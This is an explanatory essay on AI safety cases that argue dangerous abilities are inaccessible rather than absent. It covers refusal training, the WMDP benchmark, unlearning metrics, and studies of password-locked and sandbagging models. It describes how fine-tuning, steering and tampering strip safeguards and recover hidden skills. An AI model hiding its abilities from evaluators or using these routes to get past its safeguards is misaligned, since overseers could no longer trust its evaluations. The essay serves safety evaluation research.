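# Safety cases that rely on dangerous capabilities being unreachable rather than absent

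## What a safety case is, and how a model can hold abilities it does not show

In a safety case, the people responsible for a system argue step by step, from evidence, that the risks of using it in a particular setting are acceptably low. Engineers have long written them for nuclear plants, aircraft and oil platforms, and since about 2024 AI developers and governments have been working out how to write them for large AI models. Many of these AI cases must address a dangerous ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. A developer can make an inability argument, that the model lacks the ability, or an inaccessibility argument, that the people who might misuse the ability cannot reach it, whether or not the model has it. An inaccessibility argument depends entirely on what blocks access, which may be a refusal, a filter, a change to the model, or a part that the developer withholds.

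### Claims, sub-claims and evidence

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett et al., 2024) divides a safety case into four parts. The scope specifies the setting in which the argument holds, including who can use the system and how. The objectives define "safe enough"; the paper's example is a chance below one in ten million per year of an event that kills a thousand people or more. The arguments form a tree of claims in which those at the bottom, if true, together establish the one at the top. The evidence supports the claims at the bottom. Reviewers assume the system is unsafe until the developer shows otherwise.

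On 6 July 1988 an explosion and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, a large North Sea oil platform, and killed 167 people. The British government responded with *The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 1992*, which required every operator to submit a safety case to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national safety regulator. According to HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995), nobody could lawfully run an installation on the UK continental shelf after November 1995 unless HSE had accepted its safety case.

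Part of each case concerns the temporary refuge, a protected space where the crew can wait out smoke and gas. The claim is that people aboard can survive a major accident until they get off, and a sub-claim is that the refuge will stay habitable long enough for them to plan an evacuation. The evidence comes from the method in HSE's *Modelling smoke and gas ingress into offshore temporary refuges*. Engineers pressure-test the refuge to measure how fast it leaks, work out how often the air inside changes, calculate how much smoke and gas would enter, and compare the result with what a human body can stand.

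A safety case can draw a wrong conclusion from sound measurements. *Temporary Refuge Impairment Frequency (TRIF) for Normally Unattended Installations (NUI)*, a note to inspectors from the regulator HSE, describes operators who multiplied the yearly chance that a refuge would fail by the share of the year when people were aboard, and still reported the result as a yearly figure. The usual limit is one failure in 1,000 years. A refuge that fails once in 500 years, on a platform crewed a tenth of the time, would be reported as failing once in 5,000 years and would wrongly seem to meet the limit. HSE told its inspectors not to accept a lower figure without justification.

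It is hard to establish how well safety cases work. HSE's 1995 evaluation found a substantial reduction in offshore risk, but the industry had also made changes of its own after Piper Alpha. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence either way, though practitioners mostly think well of the method. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace safety cases back to the British nuclear industry in 1965 and object to how AI researchers have adapted them. A traditional safety case covers a system from the first design decisions until it goes out of service, whereas AI safety cases are mostly made at release and argue that testers looked for problems and found none. A badly done safety case becomes "paper safety", a document that rubber-stamps a decision already made. Inaccessibility arguments are especially open to this complaint, because a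 developer who first considers a dangerous ability at release has already trained it into the model and can only block access to it.

### Removing a hazard and guarding it

Chemical engineers have terms for the difference between removing a hazard and protecting people from it. Hendershot (2004), in *Inherently Safer Design*, explains them with a lawn mower, whose hazard is a sharp blade turning at high speed. A string trimmer cuts grass without a blade, so it removes the hazard, which Hendershot calls "inherent" protection. The deck around a mower's blade is passive protection, which works just by being there. A switch that disengages the blade when the operator lets go of the handle is active protection, because it has to detect a condition and respond to it. Steel-toed shoes are procedural protection, because they depend on people remembering to wear them. Inherent protection is usually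 the most reliable and procedural protection the least.

The idea goes back to Trevor Kletz of the chemical company ICI, who gave a lecture in 1977 titled "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak". Writing in the engineering magazine CEP (2012), Hendershot added a test that applies well to AI: inherent safety is so basic to a design that nobody can defeat it without changing the process itself. He also explained that engineers so often settle for guards mainly because the property that makes something dangerous can also make it useful, as flammability does for gasoline. Much biological knowledge is likewise both useful and dangerous. A model that knows how viruses spread between mammals can help a vaccine laboratory, but the same knowledge might help an attacker.

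The mower is an easy case because a gardener doesn't want to touch the blade, so the deck only has to prevent accidents. Someone who wants the blade as a weapon will try to unbolt the deck. Feakins and colleagues point out that engineers have historically kept safety cases and security cases separate. An argument about misuse needs both, because a barrier may be very reliable against carelessness but of little use against someone with a motive and time to work on it.

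### The kinds of AI safety argument

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, proposed the classification that much later work builds on. It has four categories:

- Inability: the system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even with every restriction gone.
- Control: the system may be dangerous by itself, but measures around it, such as monitoring or output filters, prevent the harm.
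- Trustworthiness: the system would behave well even if it had a clear opportunity to do harm.
- Deference: AI advisers with a good record of judgement vouch for the system.

Later writers often leave out deference and speak of inability, control and alignment, as in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026).

Showing that a model is unable to cause harm takes demanding tests. A red team, meaning people who play the attacker, lists the ways someone could do harm with an unrestricted model. It then designs harmless "proxy tasks" that stand in for the dangerous ones, and has to show that the model fails them even after further training on worked examples. Researchers at AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, have since drawn up a template for making this argument about cyberattacks.

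Clymer and colleagues give inaccessibility no category of its own. Most of it belongs under control, where they put filters, monitoring and even attempts to erase knowledge from a finished model. But every control argument, they say, requires the developer to keep the model itself out of the wrong hands, since anyone with a copy can run it with the controls off. A developer who publishes a model and still claims that nobody can reach its dangerous abilities is therefore making a control argument without meeting that condition. Refusals are harder to place because they are part of how the model behaves, and Clymer and colleagues treat resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to drop its refusals) as an example of trustworthiness.

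For some years developers could mostly avoid the problem. AISI wrote in 2024 that existing models lacked the capabilities behind certain severe risks, such as irreversible loss of human control, so capability tests were enough. That is no longer a safe assumption for biological weapons. In 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the *International AI Safety Report*. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) write in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* that once testing confirms that the unprotected model gives real help, developers can no longer make an inability case. They must instead argue from how much time and effort an attacker would need to get past the safeguards.

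### What is inside a model, and what stands around it

A language model is a network of simple processing units, and its weights are the numbers that set the strength of the connections between them. Anyone who has the weights effectively has the model. Developers set the weights in stages. During pretraining, which takes weeks or months, the model works through billions or trillions of examples, much of it text from the internet, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model makes a mistake. Developers don't enter facts one at a time, and unless they filter the data, it includes virology papers along with recipes and court judgments.

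Fine-tuning trains a finished network further on a much smaller set of data, often to shape how it responds. Refusal training is fine-tuning that teaches the model to decline certain requests. Classifiers are programs separate from the model. An input classifier checks the request and can block it before it reaches the model, and an output classifier checks the answer before the user sees it. For testing, developers also keep a helpful-only version of the model, which has no refusal training and answers everything. Clymer and colleagues use such a version as the baseline in their 2025 example. They score each answer that a red team extracts from the protected model by how close it comes to the helpful-only version's answer.

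Which of these barriers survive depends on how the developer releases the model. A hosted model stays on the company's computers and users send it requests over the internet, so the company can run classifiers, watch for abuse, close accounts and fix faults. With an open-weight model, users download the weights. They can leave out the classifiers and fine-tune the model as they like, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Estimates in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) put open models six months to a year behind the best closed ones, so an ability that is now safely behind a company's interface may soon be in a model that anyone can download.

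A model that refuses a request may still hold the knowledge needed to answer it. Pretraining builds up the model's knowledge and abilities from an enormous body of text. Refusal training is brief by comparison and rewards a change in the reply, so a model can learn to say "I can't help with that" while the weights that encode the subject change little. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier work by Jain and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" over abilities that remain underneath, and that a little more fine-tuning can bring them back. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), one team undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open model from Meta, with less than $200 of computing.

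A model can also refuse a question that it would have got wrong, and that refusal looks the same as one that conceals a real ability. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) tested 32 models on biological design and compared how often each one refused with a score for the functional risk of the protein sequences it produced. Across all the models, the two were practically unrelated (a rank correlation of −0.05). The five models that refused more than 90% of requests produced very little of concern. But among the other 27, those that refused more often also had higher risk scores, apparently because they were more capable. A refusal rate alone is therefore weak evidence of what a model could do if it stopped refusing.

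### WMDP, the usual yardstick

To find out what a model knows, researchers need a test whose results are not distorted by refusals. The most common one in this field is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) built in *The WMDP Benchmark* to measure hazardous knowledge and to test methods of removing it. It has 3,668 multiple-choice questions. *ICCU* (2026), a paper on unlearning, lists 1,273 in biology, 1,987 in cybersecurity and 408 in chemistry.

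Each question has four options. In the standard procedure, the tester checks the probabilities the model assigns to the letters A, B, C and D and takes the most probable letter as its answer. The score is the percentage of correct answers, so guessing earns about 25%. The model never has to write a reply, so refusal training has little opportunity to affect the score. Even in a test where models could refuse, the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) found that OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b declined only 0.6% of the biology questions. That model scored 86.3% in biology, and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick scored 86.4%. In 2024, Li and colleagues measured 65.5% for Zephyr-7B, a small open model of the time.

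A high WMDP score is only indirect evidence of dangerous knowledge, because experts removed any questions that contained sensitive information and the rest cover knowledge close to the dangerous kind. Li and colleagues tested whether this matters with 122 biology questions that they had held back as too sensitive to publish. The two models they tried scored about the same on these as on the public set. That is decent support for WMDP as a measure of knowledge, although it comes from two models and the same question format. A model can also sometimes pick the right option from the wording of the choices without knowing the subject, so O'Brien and colleagues put together a subset of 868 biology questions that is more resistant to this.

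The larger gap is between answering questions correctly and giving practical help. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer uses the chemistry questions in its own risk assessment but cautions that they do not show whether a model would give hazardous help in a real exchange. Two studies of novices working with AI had different results. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), where all the work was done on a computer, access to language models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to more than 17%. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a randomised trial in a physical laboratory, people who used the models more did no better, and participants rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Handling cells takes skill that is hard to convey in text. The laboratory trial used models from mid-2025, and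 stronger ones have come out since, so its result may not hold for long, but it shows that exam scores can greatly overstate how much practical help a model gives.

A model may score close to 25% because it never learned the material, or because a later alteration keeps what it learned from reaching the answer. The score is the same in both cases, and an ordinary user who asks gets nothing. The difference appears only when someone has the access, skill and money to work on the model itself. This raises the question of when inaccessibility is a good enough reason to call a model safe.

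## What it means for a capability to be absent, suppressed or withheld

Roughly, a capability is absent if a model does not have it, suppressed if the model has it but something keeps it from showing, and withheld if the developer keeps back the part of the model that carries it. A WMDP score near 25% is compatible with all three. Telling them apart requires an account of what it means for a model to have a capability, and for safety purposes the most useful accounts are based on the resources needed to make the model show it.

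### What a model would do if it tried

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* the philosophers Harding and Sharadin start from a view that they think most AI researchers hold, that a model can do a task if it does it reliably under some conditions. The conditions include the wording of the prompt and any filters around the model. On this view one failure under one prompt proves little, which seems right. But the view also counts accidental successes as capabilities. If a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, and then asks for the sum of 23 and 34, the model gives the correct answer without adding the numbers.

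Harding and Sharadin therefore add a condition, adapted from the old idea that people can do whatever they would do if they tried. They suggest a behavioural test for trying, without claiming that language models try in any rich sense. A model counts as trying to add if its answer changes when the numbers change and stays the same when only the wording changes. In the example above, the model still outputs 57 if the user replaces 23 with 24, so it was not trying to add. A model has an ability if, in some set of conditions, it reliably succeeds on the questions where it tries.

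This works well for ordinary refusals, because refusal training makes a model try less often but doesn't remove the ability. It also works for filters, because Harding and Sharadin identify a model with its weights and design and treat everything else as surroundings. If a flawless filter caught every harmful answer, the model would keep its general ability and lose only the ability to use it in that deployment. They compare this to a vase in thick bubble wrap, which a person has the general ability to break but can't break while it is wrapped.

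A refusal that never fails is a harder case for Harding and Sharadin. If refusal training were so thorough that no prompt ever got the model to try, they think we would want to say that the training had removed the ability, yet it might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried. They mention a possible fix, requiring that an action that would lead to success be practically available to the model. For a language model, an action is available to the extent that the model is likely to produce the text that carries it out. Under this requirement, a model that always refuses would lack the ability.

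That answer is little comfort when anyone can download the model's weights. A person with the weights can train the refusal away. Harding and Sharadin count the fine-tuned result as a new model, so they could say that the original lacked the ability and the attacker's model has it. That is a reasonable way to count models, but a safety case has to cover what people can easily make from the weights. Harding and Sharadin come close to this point in a footnote, where they suggest that the amount of computing needed to bring out a skill by fine-tuning could measure how hard the skill is to reach.

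Ability also comes in degrees. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) describes it as the probability that a model solves a task within a fixed amount of compute. Below a very low threshold success is practically impossible, above a higher one it is reliable, and in between it depends on chance. The middle range matters for misuse because a model that gives a working answer once in 1,000 attempts will look incapable in an ordinary test, but someone who can recognise a working answer and asks 1,000 times has a 63% chance of getting one.

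### A definition with a budget

Proud and Fram (2026), in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, define successful removal for the case where the attacker has the weights. A developer starts with a model *θ*₀ and edits it to remove a skill, which gives a new model *θ*. The removal succeeds if two conditions hold:

$$\Delta\,\mathcal{U}_{\text{retain}}(\theta;\theta_0)\;\le\;\epsilon \qquad\text{and}\qquad \max_{a\in\mathcal{A}(B),\;f\in\mathcal{F}}\;\mathcal{M}_f\big(\text{cast}(a(\theta))\big)\;\le\;\tau$$

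The symbols mean the following:

- Δ*U* is the damage the edit does to skills that the developer wants to keep, and *ε* is the most damage the developer will accept. When Proud and Fram tried to remove a model's skill in the programming language Perl, they required its success rates in two other languages, Python and Bash, to fall by less than 10 percentage points each.
- *a* is one attack, such as a fine-tuning run, and *a*(*θ*) is the model that comes out of it. *A*(*B*) is the set of all attacks that cost no more than the budget *B*.
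- *f* is one way of putting the question, and *F* is the set of all the ways considered, such as open questions, multiple choice, and yes or no.
- "cast" converts the weights to the numerical precision in which people will actually run the model. Rounding can wipe out small changes to the weights, so a test at a different precision can mislead.
- *M* is the model's score on the removed skill in format *f*, and *τ* is the highest score that still counts as safe.

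The definition requires that no attacker with a budget of *B* or less can raise the skill above *τ* in any format, and that the edit does at most *ε* of damage elsewhere. Without the limit on damage, a developer could satisfy the definition trivially by filling the weights with random numbers, which would remove every skill. It uses the maximum over attacks rather than the average because an attacker will choose whichever attack works best.

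If the attacker can get training data on the missing subject, no change to the weights can make recovery impossible. An attacker with a large enough budget, say *C*, can discard *θ* and train a new model on the subject from scratch. This works whatever the developer did to the weights, because the attacker never uses them. A larger budget never removes an option, so the worst-case score never falls as *B* grows. The budget at which the score passes *τ* is the recovery cost, which is therefore at most *C*. Proud and Fram conclude that the practical goal is to make the recovery cost as high as possible without destroying useful skills nearby.

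Nobody can compute the maximum in the formula, because nobody can run every attack. If a tester restores the skill with 50 examples, recovery requires at most 50 examples. If the tester fails, someone cleverer may still succeed with fewer. Tests therefore give only upper limits on what recovery requires, which helps critics of a safety case much more than its writers. Proud and Fram say that each failure to recover a skill in their experiments holds only for the budgets and formats they tried.

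The budget covers data, computing, time and skill as well as money, and an attacker may have plenty of one and little of another. In *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, assesses whether a red team is adequate partly by comparing its labour and skills with those of the people it stands in for. Five specialists working for a week may be a fair substitute for one amateur working for a year, but they are a poor one for a government laboratory. A claim that a capability is out of reach is therefore incomplete unless it specifies who cannot reach it.

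### Recovery compared with teaching

The amount of training needed to recover a skill shows whether recovery is within an attacker's means, but not whether the removal worked. A skill may return after little training either because it never left the weights or because any model could learn it quickly. To tell these cases apart, one can compare the training needed for recovery with the training needed to teach the same skill, to the same level, to a comparable model that never had it. If the edited model needs 50 examples and the comparison model needs 5,000, the ratio is 0.01, and nearly all of what the skill requires must still have been in the edited model. If both need 5,000, the edited model kept nothing that helps it relearn the skill.

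This gives more exact versions of the three terms:

- A capability is **absent** from a model if restoring it costs about as much as teaching it to a comparable model that never had it.
- It is **suppressed** if what supports it is still in the system that people can reach, so that restoring it costs much less than teaching it.
- It is **withheld** if the part that carries it exists but the developer has kept that part out of people's reach.

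The line between "about as much" and "much less" is arbitrary. A ratio of 0.3 is a partial removal, and reporting the ratio seems better than arguing over the label.

Choosing a comparison model is difficult, and unlearning researchers have been debating a version of this problem. *Position* (2026), a paper on how loosely the field uses the word "unlearning", reserves it for methods whose result matches a model retrained without the unwanted data. The paper classes methods designed to keep an ability that came from that data as suppression or editing, though they may be useful. It accepts the uncomfortable consequence that true unlearning must also remove any good skills that depended on the data.

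But "without the unwanted data" is ambiguous. If a developer leaves out a particular set of virology papers, the model may still infer their contents from other papers. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) calls removing the influence of particular examples "untraining", and uses "unlearning" only for matching a model that never trained on any instance of the concept. The second, stricter comparison is the right one for dangerous capabilities, because an attacker doesn't care which document the knowledge came from. It is also harder to set up, because someone has to find every instance of the concept in the training data.

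### Measuring what is left

Training a second large model just for comparison is very expensive, so researchers approximate the ratio with cheaper measures. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, use one called the compute ratio to assess GRAM, their method of putting separate subjects into separate modules during training. The compute ratio expresses what a model knows about a subject as an amount of training.

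They train an ordinary baseline model on all the data and record its loss on the subject as training goes on. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, so lower is better. To these measurements they fit a curve *L*(*s*) = *A*(*s* + *s*₀)^(−*α*), where *s* is the number of training steps. They then run the curve backwards to find the step at which the baseline had the same loss as the model under test, and divide by the step that corresponds to the baseline's final loss:

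$$\text{CR}=\frac{L^{-1}(\text{loss of the model under test})}{L^{-1}(\text{final loss of the baseline})}$$

In a made-up example, *A* = 200, *α* = 0.5, *s*₀ = 0 and training lasts 10,000 steps. The baseline's final loss is 200 ÷ √10,000 = 2.0. An edited model has a loss of 2.5 on the same subject, which the baseline had at step (200 ÷ 2.5)² = 6,400. The compute ratio is therefore 0.64, meaning that the edited model predicts text on the subject as well as the baseline did 64% of the way through training. The two losses alone don't determine this ratio. With a flatter curve, where *α* = 0.1, the same losses would give a ratio of only 0.11.

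To find out whether a subject is gone or merely suppressed, Roland and colleagues fine-tune each model on the same small sample of the removed subject and recalculate the ratio. In a test on children's stories with certain themes removed, the ratio rose from 0.78 to 0.87 for a model that had never seen the themes, and from 0.84 to 0.98, almost back to the baseline, for a model altered by an unlearning method after training. Even the model that never saw the themes scored far above zero, presumably because predicting a story about aliens depends mostly on knowing ordinary English. Other models' scores should therefore be compared with the score of the model that never saw the data.

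The compute ratio differs from the yardstick in two ways. Roland and colleagues fix the attacker's budget and measure how much the model recovers, whereas the yardstick measures the resources needed to reach a fixed level. They also measure how well the model predicts text, which falls short of showing that it can carry out a dangerous task. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) comes closer to measuring the resources needed. Its metric reflects both how well a model currently performs on the forgotten data and how hard it is to restore its performance through training. However, its guarantees assume a loss with a single smooth valley, which large neural networks don't have.

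A more direct approach is to measure how much a model has to learn before the skill appears. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, distinguish eliciting a skill that a model already has from teaching it a new one, and point out that the two can start from identical test results. Their measure, excess description length (EDL), is

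$$\text{EDL}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell_i-n\,L_{\text{test}}$$

Here *ℓᵢ* is the model's loss on the *i*-th training example just before it trains on that example, *n* is the number of examples, and *L*test is the finished model's average loss on new examples. If loss is in bits, EDL is the amount of information the model learned from the examples and can use on new ones.

Suppose that two models are guessing on a four-choice test, which costs 2 bits a question, and that fine-tuning brings both down to 0.2 bits. One of them gets there after five questions. It absorbed 5 × 1.8 = 9 bits, far too little to contain a subject, so the knowledge must already have been there. The other improves steadily over 10,000 questions, with an average excess of 0.9 bits on each, and absorbs 9,000 bits. (These numbers are invented too.)

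Donoway and colleagues use simple mathematical models to explain why the gap can be so large. A pretrained model could treat "What is 2 + 2?" as a request for the answer or for a description of the problem, and a single example can show which one the user wants. Teaching a skill, by contrast, requires examples that cover all its parts. If the skill has 100 separate parts and each example shows one at random, covering them all takes about 519 examples on average.

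Experiments on real models are consistent with this. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) finds that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights can close up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one, and that training a few thousand to tens of thousands closes 95% of it. *Bits That Count* (2026) applies EDL to tasks such as arithmetic, reading comprehension and science questions, and finds that eliciting a capability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to similar performance.

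EDL is easy to misread, though. Part of the early improvement may come from the model learning the answer format, so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer itself. The result also depends on the training method, so a poorly done fine-tuning run can mislead. EDL also averages over the whole test, so if a rule saves one bit but applies to only 1% of the questions, learning it improves the average by 0.01 bits per question. A dangerous skill could easily be that narrow, so a safety test has to be narrow as well.

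### Hard cases

Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025), in *The Elicitation Game*, trained models to answer only after a password, to see how well testers can bring out hidden skills. On Harding and Sharadin's account, such a model has the ability, since there is a prompt with which it succeeds. The skill is suppressed, but the effort needed to recover it depends on what the attacker has. Guessing a random eight-letter password could take about 209 billion attempts, while a leaked one takes no effort to use. Someone with the weights can ignore the password and fine-tune the model directly. A developer who counts only the guesses leaves these easier attacks out of *A*(*B*).

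A model may recognise a fact that it cannot state. Proud and Fram found edited models that would not name a capital city but usually picked it out when the right answer was among the candidates. Those models fail the budgeted definition as soon as *F* includes yes-or-no questions. How much this helps an attacker depends on how easily they can produce candidates. A city has few plausible alternatives, but a ten-step procedure with four options at each step has more than a million versions, too many for most people to check by hand. But if the model can judge each step separately, 40 questions are enough. Recognition of single facts can therefore help an attacker a good deal when a task breaks down into small choices.

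If a model never saw a subject but can learn it in an hour, the capability is absent by the yardstick, because the model is itself the comparison and the ratio of recovery cost to teaching cost is 1. Calling the model safe on that basis would still be reckless. Conversely, if teaching a skill costs $10 million and recovering it costs $1 million, the skill is suppressed, yet few individuals could pay to recover it. The ratio measures how thorough a removal was, but a safety case also needs the cost of recovery itself. That cost may well fall as models improve, since a model with a better grasp of general biology has less left to learn about any one virus.

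Suppose a developer keeps a model's dangerous module on its own server. Everyone may have the main file, but only approved users can send requests to the complete model. The file lacks the capability and the complete model has it, so the developer has to specify which of the two the safety case covers. An outsider could recover the capability by rebuilding the module through training, stealing it, or getting approval under false pretences, and the difficulty of recovery is that of the easiest route. Only the difficulty of rebuilding the module is a property of the weights. If the developer switches the module off but ships it inside the file, the capability is suppressed rather than withheld, and recovering it may be as easy as switching the module back on.

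A model may be able to do each step of a task but not the whole chain. If a task has 20 steps and the model gets each one right 90% of the time, it finishes without an error only 12% of the time. If better prompting or a little fine-tuning raises each step to 99%, it finishes 82% of the time. A capability can therefore look absent in a test of the whole task when a small improvement would make it work. Proud and Fram suggest that developers might use this by breaking the links between steps, which could do less harm to legitimate work than erasing the individual facts. But a person can supply the links by checking each result and feeding it into the next request. Harding and Sharadin note that inexperienced programmers might be able to create malware with a model even if the model cannot create it alone. A test of the model on its own can therefore miss what a person and the model can do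 together, which is the capability that matters for misuse.

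## The argument, premise by premise

A developer who says that a model lacks a dangerous capability has to prove something different from one who says that nobody can reach it. Researchers have worked out the first argument in more detail, and it is a useful comparison for the second.

### An inability argument from top to bottom

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, wrote out an inability argument for cyberattacks as a tree of claims. At the top is the objective that the system poses no unacceptable risk. They leave "unacceptable" in words because they think nobody can yet reliably check a model against a numerical limit. The tree then narrows:

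1. **Risk domains.** Overall risk splits into cyberattacks, weapons, loss of control and so on. The template follows cyberattacks.
2. **Known and novel attacks.** Developers can test for attacks that resemble past ones. For attacks that nobody has thought of yet, they can only promise to keep watch, revise the safety case and take the model offline in an emergency.
3. **Risk models.** Each combines an attacker, a method and a target. The main example is a "technical non-expert", such as a data analyst, who uses the model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure. The claim is that the model cannot make this person as effective as someone with one to three years of professional experience. Developers need to test only the easiest risk models, since a model that fails at those will probably fail at harder ones.
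4. **Proxy tasks.** These are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver hunts for a string of text hidden in a computer system. The developer has to show that scores on them predict real ability, ideally by giving the same exercises to people of known skill.
5. **Results.** At the bottom are the model's scores, with a further claim that the testers got the best out of it.

Goemans and colleagues also list "defeaters", which are reasons a claim might fail. For example, developers have a motive to choose tasks the model does badly on, and a government may have better training data than the testers do.

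The template suits weak models best. According to the AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, confidence in the argument should fall as scores approach the level that counts as dangerous. If danger starts at a score of 60, a model that scores 20 is probably safe even if the test is rather poor. If it scores 55, a small error in the test or in the threshold could reverse the conclusion.

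### Six premises

The inaccessibility argument needs six premises:

1. The developer knows who might misuse the capability and how much they can spend.
2. The developer has listed every route to it.
3. Each route costs more than those people can spend.
4. If a cheaper route existed, the tests would have found it.
5. All of this stays true for as long as anyone uses the model.
6. Whatever gets past the barrier does a tolerable amount of harm.

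An inability case also depends on good tests and a description of the attacker, but if the model really cannot do a task, it doesn't matter how the attacker reaches the model. When the model can do the task, the developer has to defend every route to the model, and a good test result on one route may be very weak evidence about another.

### Attackers and routes

Goemans and colleagues rank attackers in seven tiers. The lowest is a novice with up to $1,000 and several weeks, and the highest is a well-resourced state that spends between $10 million and $1 billion on an operation. Clymer and colleagues, in their 2025 example of a safety case for misuse, define a novice as someone with less than $30,000. The two papers deal with different dangers, so they don't contradict each other, but a barrier that costs $10,000 to cross would keep out the first kind of novice and admit the second. The rest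 of the argument depends on a judgement about the attacker's budget.

States are the hardest attackers to describe. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) point out in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that the capabilities of the best-equipped states are classified, so a developer can't know whether its testers match them. Their partial answer is that such states may find it easier to pursue their aims directly than to extract help from a model. That answer fails if the model is better than human experts or makes an attack much cheaper to run at scale. A developer can reasonably leave states out of a safety case, but then the case doesn't show that the model is safe against them.

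Listing the routes is harder still. For open-weight models, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) names fine-tuning, steering, editing, pruning, compression to lower precision and merging with other models, among others, and finds that current safeguards typically fail across this range. Resistance to one attack also does not carry over to the others. Proud and Fram trained three models to refuse questions about invented film directors, using a method meant to resist edits to the internal signal behind refusals. Under such edits, these models still refused at least 89% of the time, while three models with ordinary refusal training stopped refusing altogether. When Proud and Fram fine-tuned all six models, none refused more than 20% of the time after eight training steps, the smallest number they measured.

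*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025), however, reports that the success of some attacks on a model's internals correlates with the success of prompt-based attacks that the testers had held back. Testing a few kinds of attack can therefore give a rough idea of how well a model will resist others. But because this is only a correlation, the tests can still miss an attack that works, and one such attack is enough to reach the dangerous capability.

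A developer could avoid relying on the list of attack routes by making one argument that covers every route. If the weights do not contain the knowledge, any attack on them has to bring it in from outside. This argument works for capabilities that are absent, or withheld on a server the attacker cannot enter, but not for suppressed ones, where the developer still has to rely on a list that may be incomplete.

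### What a failed attack proves

No change to the weights can keep out an attacker with enough data and money, so the premise about cost is a claim about how much an attack requires. *TamperBench* (2026) observes that cheap fine-tuning methods are making tampering more accessible, which tends to lower that amount. The estimate comes from tests in which someone attacked the model and failed, or succeeded only at great expense, so it is only as reliable as those tests.

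If a red team with at least as much labour and skill as the real attackers can't get dangerous work out of the model, the attackers presumably can't either. But as Redwood Research explains, such tests put an upper bound on the risk only while the model, its surroundings and the known methods of attack stay the same. No red team can match the whole machine-learning research community, and attackers will be able to use that community's later discoveries.

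The testers also have to bring out the model's full ability, which prompting often fails to do. Fine-tuning on the task should do better if the model underperforms on the training examples as well as on the test, and if training penalises the underperformance enough to stop it. Fine-tuning can also fail for ordinary reasons, such as having too few expert demonstrations because they are expensive. Human methods may also suit the model poorly. On one set of research tasks, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as people did, so training them to copy people could have made them worse.

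To test how well elicitation works, researchers need models whose hidden abilities they already know. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models of about 7 billion parameters to answer well when the prompt contained a password and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password. The tasks included 3,837 programming problems, 12,500 mathematics problems and 15,439 multiple-choice questions.

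When answers were long, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains so little information. Training on one subject usually recovered hidden performance in the others too.

Testers recovered less of the locked model's ability when they lacked good demonstrations. Training on demonstrations from a mediocre model often left the locked model far below its real level. In another experiment, Greenblatt and colleagues had no demonstrations and used reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for correct answers. This recovered most of the programming ability but did worse on mathematics, where the locked model was imitating such a weak model that it seldom produced a correct solution to reward. A red team testing for weapons skills could easily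 have few expert demonstrations to train on, while a well-connected attacker has plenty.

Locks of this kind may also be unusually easy to undo. When Greenblatt and colleagues built the lock into very small models from the start of training, unlocking took two to four times as much data as for models they had locked afterwards.

Hofstätter and colleagues (2025) compared several elicitation methods on locked models and concluded that prompting and fine-tuning could bring out the hidden skills, but that activation steering, which changes a model's internal signals while it runs, could not. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) overturned the finding about steering, at least for multiple-choice questions. Across eleven locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, a different form of steering recovered 94–101% of the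 gap between locked and unlocked scores without changing the weights. On three models that Hofstätter and colleagues had released, it recovered 99%, 94% and 44% of the gap. It failed on models with an added defence that scrambles the relevant signals each time the model runs.

The method does need a few recordings of the model working at full ability, and for the locked models these came from runs with the password. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) raises the obvious objection that testers who know the password don't need an elicitation method. Even so, a developer writing a safety case in 2025 could have cited the best comparison available to rule out steering as a route to the capability, and by August 2026 that would have looked like a mistake.

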